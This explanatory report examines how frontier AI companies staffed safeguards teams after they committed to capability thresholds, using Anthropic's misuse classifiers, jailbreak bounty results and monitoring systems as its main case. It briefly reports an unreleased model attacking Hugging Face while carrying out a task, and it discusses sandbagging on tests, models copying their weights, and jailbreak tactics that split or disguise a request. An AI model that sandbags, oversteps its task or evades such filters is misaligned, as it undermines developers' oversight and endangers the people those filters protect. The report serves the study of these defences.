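# The growth of deployment safeguards teams at frontier AI companies after capability-threshold commitments

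## What capability thresholds require and who does the work

In 2023, frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began publishing promises about what they would do if their models became dangerous. Under these promises, once a model can give real help with something like making a biological weapon, the company will have stronger protections in place before it offers the model to customers. To keep such a promise, a company needs people to build the filters, watch for abuse, ban the abusers and repair the filters when they fail.

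These promises may have led companies to put safety staff on blocking misuse at the expense of learning to oversee models. Overseeing a model means judging and correcting what it does, so that the company can train it to behave as intended even where people struggle to check its work. A company could do both jobs, but experienced safety staff are scarce, so assigning engineers to filters leaves fewer to work on oversight.

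Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most on this subject, so much of the evidence comes from one company. But capability-threshold commitments are common across the industry. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI safety non-profit METR, lists twelve developers with such policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

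### The if-then form

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company says it needs stronger protections. A threshold commitment is the company's published promise to have specific protections in place when a model reaches that level.

The clearest example of the if-then form is in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), published in 2025. The threshold behind the company's first upgrade is called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic must then meet AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which consists of a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained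 model.

Anthropic's testers have to show that a model is far enough below the threshold. If they cannot, the company treats the model as though it had crossed it. The testers run the full set of tests when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one they tested fully, which means either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as raw computing power) or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities.

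Anthropic brought ASL-3 into force in May 2025 because of doubt about whether Claude Opus 4 needed its protections. The company wrote that it had not yet determined this, and that it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that the model did not need them.

If the protections are not ready, the policy lets Anthropic use stopgaps that give the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or sending questions on a dangerous subject to a weaker model. If it cannot do that, it must withdraw the model. Anthropic allowed itself to continue training once it met the security standard, even if it had not met the deployment standard. Late misuse protections can therefore delay a product launch without stopping the training of the next model, which depends on meeting the security standard.

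### What the ASL-3 deployment standard covers

To meet the deployment standard, Anthropic has to satisfy seven criteria:

- map the ways in which an adversary could cause a catastrophe with the deployed system;
- build several layers of defence, so that a later layer catches what slips past an earlier one;
- have red-teamers (people who attack the system on purpose) show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help with any consistency;
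- find and repair new breaches before they add meaningfully to an attacker's abilities;
- state in advance what evidence would show that the system is running within the accepted risk, and review that evidence regularly;
- decide when trusted users may have a version with weaker protections, and which other controls make up the difference;
- document how all this holds when a partner company hosts the model.

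A company needs a standing team to meet criteria like these, not just a one-off project to build a filter, because most of the work is ongoing. Attackers find new methods, customers ask for exemptions, and Anthropic promised to re-approve the whole arrangement at least once a year.

The criteria are also less strict than they appear. Anthropic set no minimum hours or pass mark for the red-teaming, reasoning that a sensible pass mark depends on how good monitoring and repairs are. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the evidence is good enough and then share the decision with the board.

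Anthropic aimed the standard only at CBRN weapons, specifically at extended help across a whole weapons project, beyond what a person could manage without a language model. The main target is the universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats a model's protections across most questions in a dangerous field. Anthropic excluded jailbreaks that are not universal. It also excluded single facts that anyone can look up, and gave the chemical formula for sarin as an example. The reasoning seems to be that a weapons project needs many correct answers in a row, so a jailbreak that yields only one does not help a novice much. Anthropic's ordinary usage policy covers fraud, harassment and disinformation.

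Anthropic designed ASL-3 to withstand sophisticated non-state groups. The security standard covers criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, hacktivists and state programmes that attack indiscriminately. It excludes the ten or so non-state groups with the resources of a state, and state programmes that single out Anthropic. Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, the month of the ASL-3 launch. Its only revision was to exclude all sophisticated insiders; the previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic described the change as minor.

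These criteria and exclusions are Anthropic's own, and one should not read them into the promises of other companies. The main dates, with the other two large developers alongside, run as follows:

- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first RSP. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework follows in December, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.
- October 2024: Anthropic issues version 2.0 of the RSP, together with non-binding plans for the classifiers, monitoring and access controls that would make up ASL-3.
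- May 2025: Anthropic activates ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4.
- July 2025: OpenAI makes its first precautionary "High" designation in biology.
- February 2026: Anthropic replaces the RSP with version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite that adds published roadmaps of safety goals and regular reports on risk. Further revisions brought it to version 3.4 by July.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels. A "High" model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a "Critical" model creates a new kind of route. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI promised protections before release for High models and during development for Critical ones. It had not yet specified the protections for Critical models, and it promised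 to halt further development until it had.

That promise first applied to a real model in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in cyberattack for Astra, a model it had yet to release. It paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which likened the approach to OpenAI's handling of biology in 2025. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation in *Path to Astra*. It was still applying its 2025 framework, which it was already rewriting, as Constantin (2026) had reported two weeks earlier in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

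Google DeepMind specifies less in advance. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels as the main thresholds, and in April 2026 the company added lower Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Below each critical level is an alert threshold, meant to be triggered early enough for staff to draw up a response plan. They then choose protections to suit the case. Before a model at a critical level can be released, they must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must accept it. In judging the risk, staff may consider whether other public models already offer the same ability with weaker protections. OpenAI has a similar but stricter clause, which requires it to announce publicly any adjustment it makes on this basis and to stay more protective than the other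 developer.

| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological trigger | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Meaningful help to novices in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Protection against misuse | Seven criteria, set in advance | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, with an illustrative menu | A set chosen for the case, plus a safety case |
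| Protection of the weights | ASL-3 security standard | "High" security controls | Recommended "Security level 2+" |
| Where misalignment enters | A model able to do an entry-level Anthropic researcher's job | High cyber ability, for large-scale internal use | Stealth and situational awareness; acceleration or automation of AI research |

The last row bears directly on staffing. In all three frameworks, the biological threshold requires misuse protections and security. The duty to address misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend, comes mostly from other thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, pointed out that cybersecurity is the only tracked category that triggers this duty directly at OpenAI. A separate provision requires a report on misalignment for highly capable models that can also act for long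 periods without direction. Anthropic and OpenAI both upgraded their protections for biology first, so the first large body of work they had to take on was for misuse.

Anthropic's equivalent duty came later and was less sharply defined. Under version 2.2 of its policy, it had to write an affirmative case on misalignment once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but acknowledged that this was increasingly hard to rule out with confidence, and published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Companies can still do oversight research that no threshold requires, but that research did not have the same deadline.

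### The kinds of safety work

Misuse starts with a person, such as a customer who persuades a model to explain how to grow a pathogen, while misalignment starts with the model itself. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* recounts that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task. OpenAI had built the distinction into its framework in 2025, with separate lists of protections against a malicious user and a misaligned model.

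Four kinds of staff work on these dangers. Safeguards teams build and run the protections on deployed models. The plans Anthropic published in October 2024 give a fair picture of the work. The teams vet partners who want looser settings, train classifiers (separate models that flag or block dangerous requests and answers), send suspicious conversations to a stronger model for closer review, and retrain the classifiers after a new jailbreak. OpenAI's list of possible safeguards adds human investigators, account bans and referrals to the police. Google DeepMind's includes user verification and bounties for people who report flaws.

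Security staff protect the model weights, because a thief who has them can run the model without any of the deployment safeguards. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 security standard to take roughly 5–10% of all employees, the only staffing figure it gave for any of these jobs.

Dangerous-capability testers determine whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's testers examine five stages of making a biological threat, from idea to release. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

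Oversight researchers study how to detect problems in a model's output and correct the model. For example, they might train a second model to find flaws in a program too long for any reviewer to read.

Companies' teams do not divide neatly along these lines. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed the gravest risks, from bioweapons to excessive autonomy, until the company dissolved it in late July 2026 and handed biology and cybersecurity to other groups. This account comes from a Russian news report, *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026) ("OpenAI has disbanded its team on extreme AI risks"), which cites the Financial Times. The testing continued, but outsiders can no longer track that work by counting the members of one team.

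### Where the boundaries blur

Some techniques can protect against both malicious people and a misaligned model. Anthropic counts harmlessness training among its baseline protections against misuse, though this training shapes the model's behaviour in general. OpenAI lists steering a model's internal activity as a defence against both malicious users and deception by the model itself, and it notes that resistance to jailbreaks and monitoring of use would also constrain a misaligned model. Google DeepMind notes that security controls that stop a thief from taking a model's weights may also stop the model from copying itself elsewhere.

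OpenAI worries about sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it would in real use. Sandbagging on a biology test would cause the company to underrate the danger of misuse, and the cause would be the model's own behaviour. People who work out how to detect sandbagging are therefore doing something close to oversight research.

The overlap has grown most in monitoring. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a system in which classifiers flag suspicious activity for automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, actions and tool use. OpenAI designed it to raise an alert within 30 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and Constantin put the extra computing required at about 20%. The design closely resembles one Anthropic sketched in 2024 to catch people trying to make weapons, except that OpenAI's system looks for misconduct by the model itself. By November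 2026, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most settings, inside and outside the company, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

An engineer who moves from oversight research to building such a monitor might count as a loss to oversight under one definition but not another. We can't tell from job titles and team names which definition is right.

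## What it takes to build and run misuse classifiers

The best-documented misuse classifiers are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. These are smaller language models that run alongside Claude, check what people ask and what Claude answers, and stop the answer if it would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic also trains Claude itself to refuse such requests, but determined users can often get around that training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in tests with thousands of automated attacks, 86% succeeded against a version of Claude with only the refusal training, and fewer than 5% succeeded once the classifiers were added.

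Attackers found ways through successive versions, and every version also blocked some innocent users, so Anthropic's staff had to keep working on both problems.

### From written rules to a working filter

Staff start by writing a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes buying and purifying controlled chemicals, and the permitted list includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. The permitted list is essential because without clear examples of harmless chemistry, the classifier blocks too much of it.

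Next, a version of Claude without refusal training writes and answers questions covering every category on both lists, so the team gets a large set of labelled examples without having to collect real ones. The team multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also has a model generate new attacks, and it adds ordinary harmless questions so that the classifier trains on plenty of normal use.

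Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier reads the user's whole prompt before Claude answers. The output classifier reads Claude's answer as Claude produces it, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its task is harder because the first sentence of a dangerous answer may look innocent, so the researchers trained it to estimate, after every token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer.

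Holding back each answer until Claude had finished it would make the product feel slow. But blocking during generation can't take back text the user has already seen, and a false alarm halfway through ruins a legitimate answer.

If the team lowers the classifier's blocking threshold, it catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent people. Either rate means little without the other, and the early tests are a good example of this.

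### The early tests

Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype that put security ahead of everything else. They used HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, to invite 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. The attackers had ten questions about CBRN weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. An automated grader compared each answer with what an unprotected model would give, and counted it as a success for the attacker if it had at least half the detail.

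No attacker got answers to all ten questions. Of the 113 reports the attackers submitted, only nine contained answers to more than six questions, and none contained more than five when the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model gives. The headline figure of more than 3,000 hours of attacks is conservative. The researchers' central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, though this relied partly on participants' own accounts of their time.

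In one report that looked like a complete success, the classifier had correctly flagged the dangerous answers. But a fault in the surrounding software, which even good classifier research would not have fixed, let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and was expensive to run because each classifier was as large as the model it protected. These problems made it impractical as a commercial product. A filter that refuses almost half of all traffic will block many attacks simply because it refuses so much, so the test did not show whether a usable version could be nearly as strong.

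The researchers then built a cheaper version from a smaller model, with a longer list of permitted content. This version cut successful automated attacks from 86% to under 5%, while raising refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The increase in refusals amounted to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic's post announcing the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), acknowledged that it was not statistically significant.

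One system withstood 3,000 hours of human attack. A second system, which human attackers never targeted, raised refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, but it covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the wider CBRN rules, it refused about 1.74% of real traffic, more than four times as much.

Sharma and colleagues also roughly estimated how much partial protection helps against a project with many steps. Their best attacker got detailed answers to six questions in ten. If each step is an independent 60% chance, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. They presented their own version of this model only as an illustration. The result depends heavily on the steps being independent, but a jailbreak that works on one question is more likely to work on the next.

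A public test in February 2025 produced a universal jailbreak. Anthropic put a protected model online for a week with eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people got past the first question. No one got the model to answer all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal method and another had come close. It later estimated that each of the four had needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50.

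The test was in some ways easier for participants than a real attack would be. They could check their answers instantly with the grader, whereas a real weapons-maker would have to try the recipe. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when normally it would have been repairing them. Still, a few hundred motivated people broke the filter within a week. The classifiers made a jailbreak hard to find, but once someone found one, protection depended on how fast staff could notice the breach and fix it.

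### The 2026 system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that the main weakness came from checking questions and answers separately. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless-looking material, or get Claude to answer in disguised terms that made sense only to someone who had seen the question. These tricks made Claude less capable. Its accuracy on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with another. But the difference between the two attacks suggested that attackers could find one that reduced its accuracy less.

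The researchers replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which reads the question and answer together. This more than halved the rate of serious breaches but cost 50% more to run. They then added a cheaper classifier in front, which sends only suspicious conversations to the expensive one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time, but the user doesn't notice it.

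In the final version, the first stage is a probe, which takes numbers that Claude already computes while it writes, multiplies them by learned weights, and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues calculated, for two of Google's open models, that a probe on the larger one needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running the smaller one as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion. The probe sends around 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a full classifier.

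The researchers compared four designs, testing each with paid attackers and eight CBRN questions. They counted a breach as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | High-risk breaches | Attack queries | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
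| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe plus classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The refusal figure for the last design comes from a trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that design and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic said the design required about 1% more computing, down from 23.7%.

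The fall in cost is the best supported of these results. Anthropic also advertised an 87% fall in refusals, comparing the new 0.05% with the 0.38 points of January 2025. The fall is only about a third when measured against the first design in the table, a later build of the same two-classifier approach, and both intermediate designs refused fewer people than the final one. The security ranking is even less certain. At the two-stage design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce fewer than two high-risk breaches, so finding only one could easily be luck. Cunningham and colleagues also disclosed that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, using automated tools and substantial effort.

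Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic's own staff, but other companies use similar designs. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for running language models, OpenAI screens all traffic to its GPT-5 reasoning models with a fast classifier that picks out biology content, followed by a reasoning model that decides whether the user may see the answer. Google DeepMind uses probes on Gemini to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks. However, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that protections varied greatly between companies and between fields, and that testers could break some of them quickly and cheaply. The variation between companies matters because an attacker who fails with one company's model can try another's.

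### The layers around the classifier

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. They were smaller than the ones tested in February and tuned to refuse less. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledged that the live system might therefore be easier to break than the February results implied. The company relied on several other layers of protection to compensate.

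An offline classifier checks conversations after they happen, so it can be larger and slower than one that has to keep up with a live conversation. It cannot stop the answers it checks, but it can find jailbreaks that got past the live filter and measure how often that filter blocks innocent people. Staff need both, because if they looked only at blocked conversations, they would never learn about the attacks they had missed.

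Anthropic also pays outsiders to attack the live system, with rewards from $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. If a jailbreak takes 50 hours of skilled work, the top reward comes to $520 an hour. The company has to keep checking that its rewards are high enough, because people will sell a jailbreak on the black market if it is worth more there. It hires specialist firms to watch criminal forums for jailbreaks on sale and for stolen login keys belonging to customers with exemptions.

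Exemptions are for customers whose legitimate work the classifiers would otherwise block. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a manual check that the organisation is genuine, has adequate security and has kept to the usage policy. Monitoring continues after approval, and staff can switch the filter back on if a customer goes beyond what the exemption allows.

When someone reports a jailbreak, staff use a language model to write many variations of it, then retrain the classifier on them. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier attack trials, training on the first half and testing on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Producing the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, but deploying it could take days. Anthropic expected most fixes to take one to ten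 days. A flaw in the whole design could take weeks or months to fix, because researchers might have to invent a new defence.

The repair also raised the rate of wrongful blocks on a set of difficult but legitimate biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could reverse this with another round of training on more examples of harmless advanced biology.

Anthropic forecast that, with all the layers in place, a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak of its own system would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The protection depends on staff to make repairs, because a published jailbreak would otherwise keep working indefinitely.

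### Who does the work

Keeping the classifiers running in Anthropic's products involves at least six continuing jobs:

- building the classifiers into the systems that deliver Claude to customers;
- keeping those systems fast and affordable while the classifiers run;
- changing the systems whenever the classifiers change;
- dealing with customers whose legitimate work the classifiers block;
- deciding which customers should have exemptions;
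- making sure that partner companies which offer Claude on their own platforms apply the same rules and run the same filters.

Different departments do these jobs under different managers, and many of the people involved have other work they consider more urgent. The last job illustrates the difficulty. Anthropic runs the same live classifiers on its partners' platforms as on its own, but offline monitoring and rapid repair differ somewhat there, so engineers must maintain more than one arrangement.

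Only part of the work on misuse classifiers needs researchers, who devise new kinds of classifier, work out why a class of attack gets through and design tests that give meaningful results. Biologists and weapons specialists decide which questions, if answered, would really help an attacker. Policy staff turn that judgement into written rules and assess exemption requests. Engineers make the classifier run on every conversation without slowing conversations down, and keep it running. Anthropic treats any period when the output classifier stops working and harmful answers get through as worse than a jailbreak in circulation.

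The two research papers give a rough idea of the proportions. In the 2025 paper, most of the named jobs were research (generating data, training classifiers and designing evaluations). Three people built the streaming output classifiers, with support from two others. In the 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues credit six people with developing the probes and classifiers and fourteen with building the infrastructure; two people are in both groups. Author lists don't show hours worked, and they leave out most of the people who handle complaints and exemptions. But the shift toward infrastructure is what one would expect as a research project becomes part of a product. A head count of everyone working on classifiers would therefore greatly overstate the number of researchers involved.

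### A worked example: 10 million conversations a day

Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations a day, an invented figure, and its new classifiers raise the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That adds 38,000 refusals a day. Suppose also that 100 of the 10 million conversations come from people trying to make a weapon, and that the classifiers catch all of them. Then only 1 in 380 of the extra refusals is correct, and the other 37,900 go to people with legitimate questions.

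The staff cannot read them all, so they take a sample and look for patterns. A reviewer who spent three minutes on each would get through 160 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need almost 240 reviewers to read every one.

Suppose the team finds that the classifier is blocking many nursing students who ask about bacterial toxins. A policy specialist and a biologist have to decide whether the rules should allow those questions. If the rules should allow them but don't, someone rewrites the list of permitted content and generates new training examples. If the rules already allow them, the classifier has learned the boundary badly and a researcher has to find out why. Either way, the team retrains the classifier and tests it against its whole collection of old attacks, because a classifier that is more lenient with nurses may also be more lenient with attackers who claim to be nurses.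 Engineers then release the new version on the company's own products and its partners' platforms. Support staff respond to the students while this work is under way. A vaccine laboratory may need an exemption even if the classifier works well, and someone has to check that the laboratory exists.

Better research can greatly reduce this burden. At the prototype's rate of 44%, the same company would turn away 4.4 million conversations a day. At the 2026 system's rate of 0.05%, it would turn away 5,000, few enough for about 30 reviewers to read. However, most people never ask about pathogens, so biologists and medical workers receive a large share of the refusals, and they are also among the users with the most to gain from the model.

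### Fable 5 and the return of broad blocking

Although the figures from January 2026 suggested that false alarms had become rare, Anthropic chose to accept many more of them when it launched Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, in June 2026. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all questions about biology. The company calls this a "safety margin", meaning that staff knowingly set the classifier to block requests that are probably harmless and let through only those that look very clearly safe. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier launch.

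Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explained that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months, so the company released Fable 5 with a crude filter and refined it afterwards. Blocked questions went to a less capable model, which reduced the disruption for users. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. The August update cut these diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. Fable 5 still could not help with professional biology or drug development, because virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

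A low refusal rate applies only to a particular model and set of rules. When a new model can do more damage, staff may have to widen the filter to block more requests, then start narrowing it again.

Cyberattacks needed separate rules, so Anthropic sorted requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to clearly benign ones such as fixing a known flaw. Requests in the middle are hard to classify because a security tester with permission and a criminal may ask for the same thing. The company also drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of reported jailbreaks. Staff score how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. They can raise the resulting level but never lower it. To apply such a scale, staff need to know what attackers can already do with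 ordinary tools.

Another Fable 5 safeguard restricted requests about developing frontier language models without telling users when it applied. Simon Willison, a software developer, reproduced Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because it has to withstand people probing it for weaknesses, whereas an invisible one could ship quickly with few false positives. After users complained, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made the wrong trade-off. It made the restriction visible, which created more engineering work, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

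Teams also have to maintain classifiers for more areas than before. By autumn 2026, Anthropic was running classifiers on every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 for cybersecurity, biology, frontier model development and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). These classifiers also check material the user didn't type, such as web search results and files, so a sentence on someone else's web page can cause a customer's answer to be blocked. Support staff then have to work out what triggered the filter before anyone can decide whether to change it.

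## How safeguards teams grew from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's October 2024 plans for ASL-3 protections implied substantial hiring. Over the next two years, the company named a safeguards research team, brought in a new head for its safeguards organisation, and advertised for machine-learning engineers and weapons specialists. Anthropic almost certainly had more people working on safeguards in 2026 than in 2024, but the size of the increase is unclear because none of these announcements gave the size of the whole safeguards organisation.

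The evidence of growth comes almost entirely from Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have people working on safeguards, but Anthropic's hiring doesn't show that their teams grew at the same rate, or at all.

### Anthropic's safeguards organisation

Anthropic introduced its Safeguards Research Team in 2025, after releasing the first Constitutional Classifiers. Mrinank Sharma led the team, and the announcement named nine other members. They planned to work on jailbreak resistance, automated red teaming (using software to search for attacks), and monitoring for misuse and misalignment.

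The team had ten listed members, but they weren't necessarily all new hires. Sharma and Meg Tong, another member, are listed first on the classifier paper, so at least part of the team was doing this work before the team had a name. The list also leaves people out. The team worked closely with the Anthropic Fellows Program, and a fellow could spend months on jailbreaks without being listed as a member. The team also planned to run some projects through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors.

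The ten-person research team worked alongside a broader Safeguards organisation, which built the deployment infrastructure, put the safety mechanisms into operation and maintained the policies for users. Most of the continuing work of running a classifier, such as keeping it fast and dealing with blocked customers, resembles that organisation's job more than the researchers'. Anthropic put the researchers close to the operational staff so that they could quickly learn whether their methods worked in a real product.

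Later in 2025, after Anthropic had activated ASL-3, its head of Safeguards advertised for staff in a forum post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. He had joined a few weeks earlier from Google DeepMind, where he had worked on similar problems. The roles were at different levels, some in management, and mostly in San Francisco and New York. He was recruiting managers as well as engineers, which suggests that he expected to need more managers as the organisation grew, although he may also have been replacing people who had left.

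Applicants needed a strong background in machine learning, in research or in industry, but no experience in safety. Hiring an engineer from an online shop, for example, would increase the number of people working on AI safety without drawing anyone away from oversight research. But the requirements show only who could apply. The post also ran on a forum where many readers already cared about AI safety, and some of them might otherwise have gone into oversight research.

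By July 2026 Anthropic was hiring for different skills. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, described a series of openings for enforcement analysts, including one for radiological and nuclear harms and others for chemicals and explosives. The jobs involved no coding and paid in the mid to upper $200,000s. Anthropic wanted practical expertise in fields such as biology and explosives, and people who could think like an attacker trying to get past its defences.

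The apparent shift in safeguards work from engineers to weapons experts between the two rounds of hiring may mainly reflect which job advertisements got attention. The head of Safeguards said in 2025 that Anthropic was also hiring for non-technical safety roles.

Some of the 2026 vacancies had little to do with capability thresholds. Anthropic also wanted analysts for financial fraud, which ASL-3 doesn't cover. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including rival developers that trained their models on Claude's answers. That would be roughly $1.7–2.3 billion of the $33 billion it took in during the first nine months of the year. Anthropic would need staff to enforce its terms even if it had never made a threshold commitment, and a count of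 the whole Safeguards organisation would include them.

### What vacancies and team names leave out

Job advertisements are evidence that a company wants to hire, but they don't show how much its team grew. One advertisement may lead to five hires or none, and a new hire may replace someone who resigned. Measuring growth would require the numbers of people who joined and left, and neither Constantin's article nor the 2025 recruitment post gives them. Vacancies are more useful for finding out which skills a company thinks it lacks.

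Counting staff by team name causes a different problem. When OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in July 2026, the count would have fallen to zero even if every member had kept testing the same models. It would also be wrong to count any growth in the groups that took over the work as new hiring.

At Anthropic, a headcount could instead overstate growth, because the Safeguards organisation includes both people who write policy and people who build infrastructure. A company that put these groups under one head for the first time would appear to have created a large safeguards team, even if it had only reorganised existing staff. Two companies with identical staff could also report very different numbers, depending on whether they counted the engineers who connect classifiers to the product.

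Growth at one company can overstate growth across the industry, because some hires come from other companies. When the head of Safeguards left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, Anthropic gained an experienced person, but the number of people working on safeguards across the industry did not change. His move also shows that Google DeepMind already had staff on similar work, though not how many. If much of Anthropic's growth came from hires like this one, its safeguards team could double while the industry total barely changed.

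Even an accurate headcount would leave out the work that companies have automated. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents (models carrying out tasks with some independence) doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checks each action before the agent can carry it out. That month, the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total.

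A separate system reviews what the agents have already done. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks and passes about 50 of the most serious to people, which a few reviewers could handle. The system monitors Anthropic's own agents, not its customers, but in either case a company can expand its monitoring enormously while hiring hardly anyone.

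### Growth compared with the whole company

A safeguards team that doubles in size has gained priority only if the rest of the company has grown more slowly. Anthropic's overall growth rate between September 2025 and September 2026 can be roughly estimated.

thezvi, a newsletter that went through Anthropic's share prospectus in detail, gives a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September 2026. Mint reports that revenue per employee over the previous twelve months was $6.6 million, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. The earlier headcount follows from the earlier revenue, which takes three steps to estimate:

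1. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, which Mint describes as a rise of 1,206%. Revenue in the same months of 2025 must then have been about $2.5 billion.
2. The last quarter of 2024 also belongs to the earlier twelve months. The Indian Express reports that revenue grew twelvefold to about $4.6 billion in 2025, so revenue for the whole of 2024 was about $380 million, and the last quarter can't have brought in more than that.
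3. Revenue for the twelve months to September 2025 was therefore between about $2.5 billion and $2.9 billion. Dividing by $1.4 million gives roughly 1,800 to 2,100 employees.

By this estimate, Anthropic grew to between two and a half and three times its size in a year. The estimate assumes that the company divided revenue by the number of employees at the end of the period in both years. The 2026 figures fit this assumption, since $35 billion divided by 5,300 employees is $6.6 million per employee.

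If Anthropic had 100 safeguards staff in September 2025 (an invented number), it would have needed about 250 to 300 a year later to keep them at the same share of the company. A company growing this fast would be expected to list many safeguards vacancies even if it gave safeguards no more priority than before. To show that safeguards staff had become a larger share of the company, Anthropic would have to publish the size of its safeguards organisation at two dates.

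Anthropic once estimated that the ASL-3 security standard would take 5–10% of all employees. That share would be between 90 and 210 people in September 2025 and between 265 and 530 a year later. These would be security staff, not people running misuse classifiers, but the increase is an example of how a commitment that takes a constant share of staff can create hundreds of new posts as a company grows.

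### Safety spending in the share prospectus

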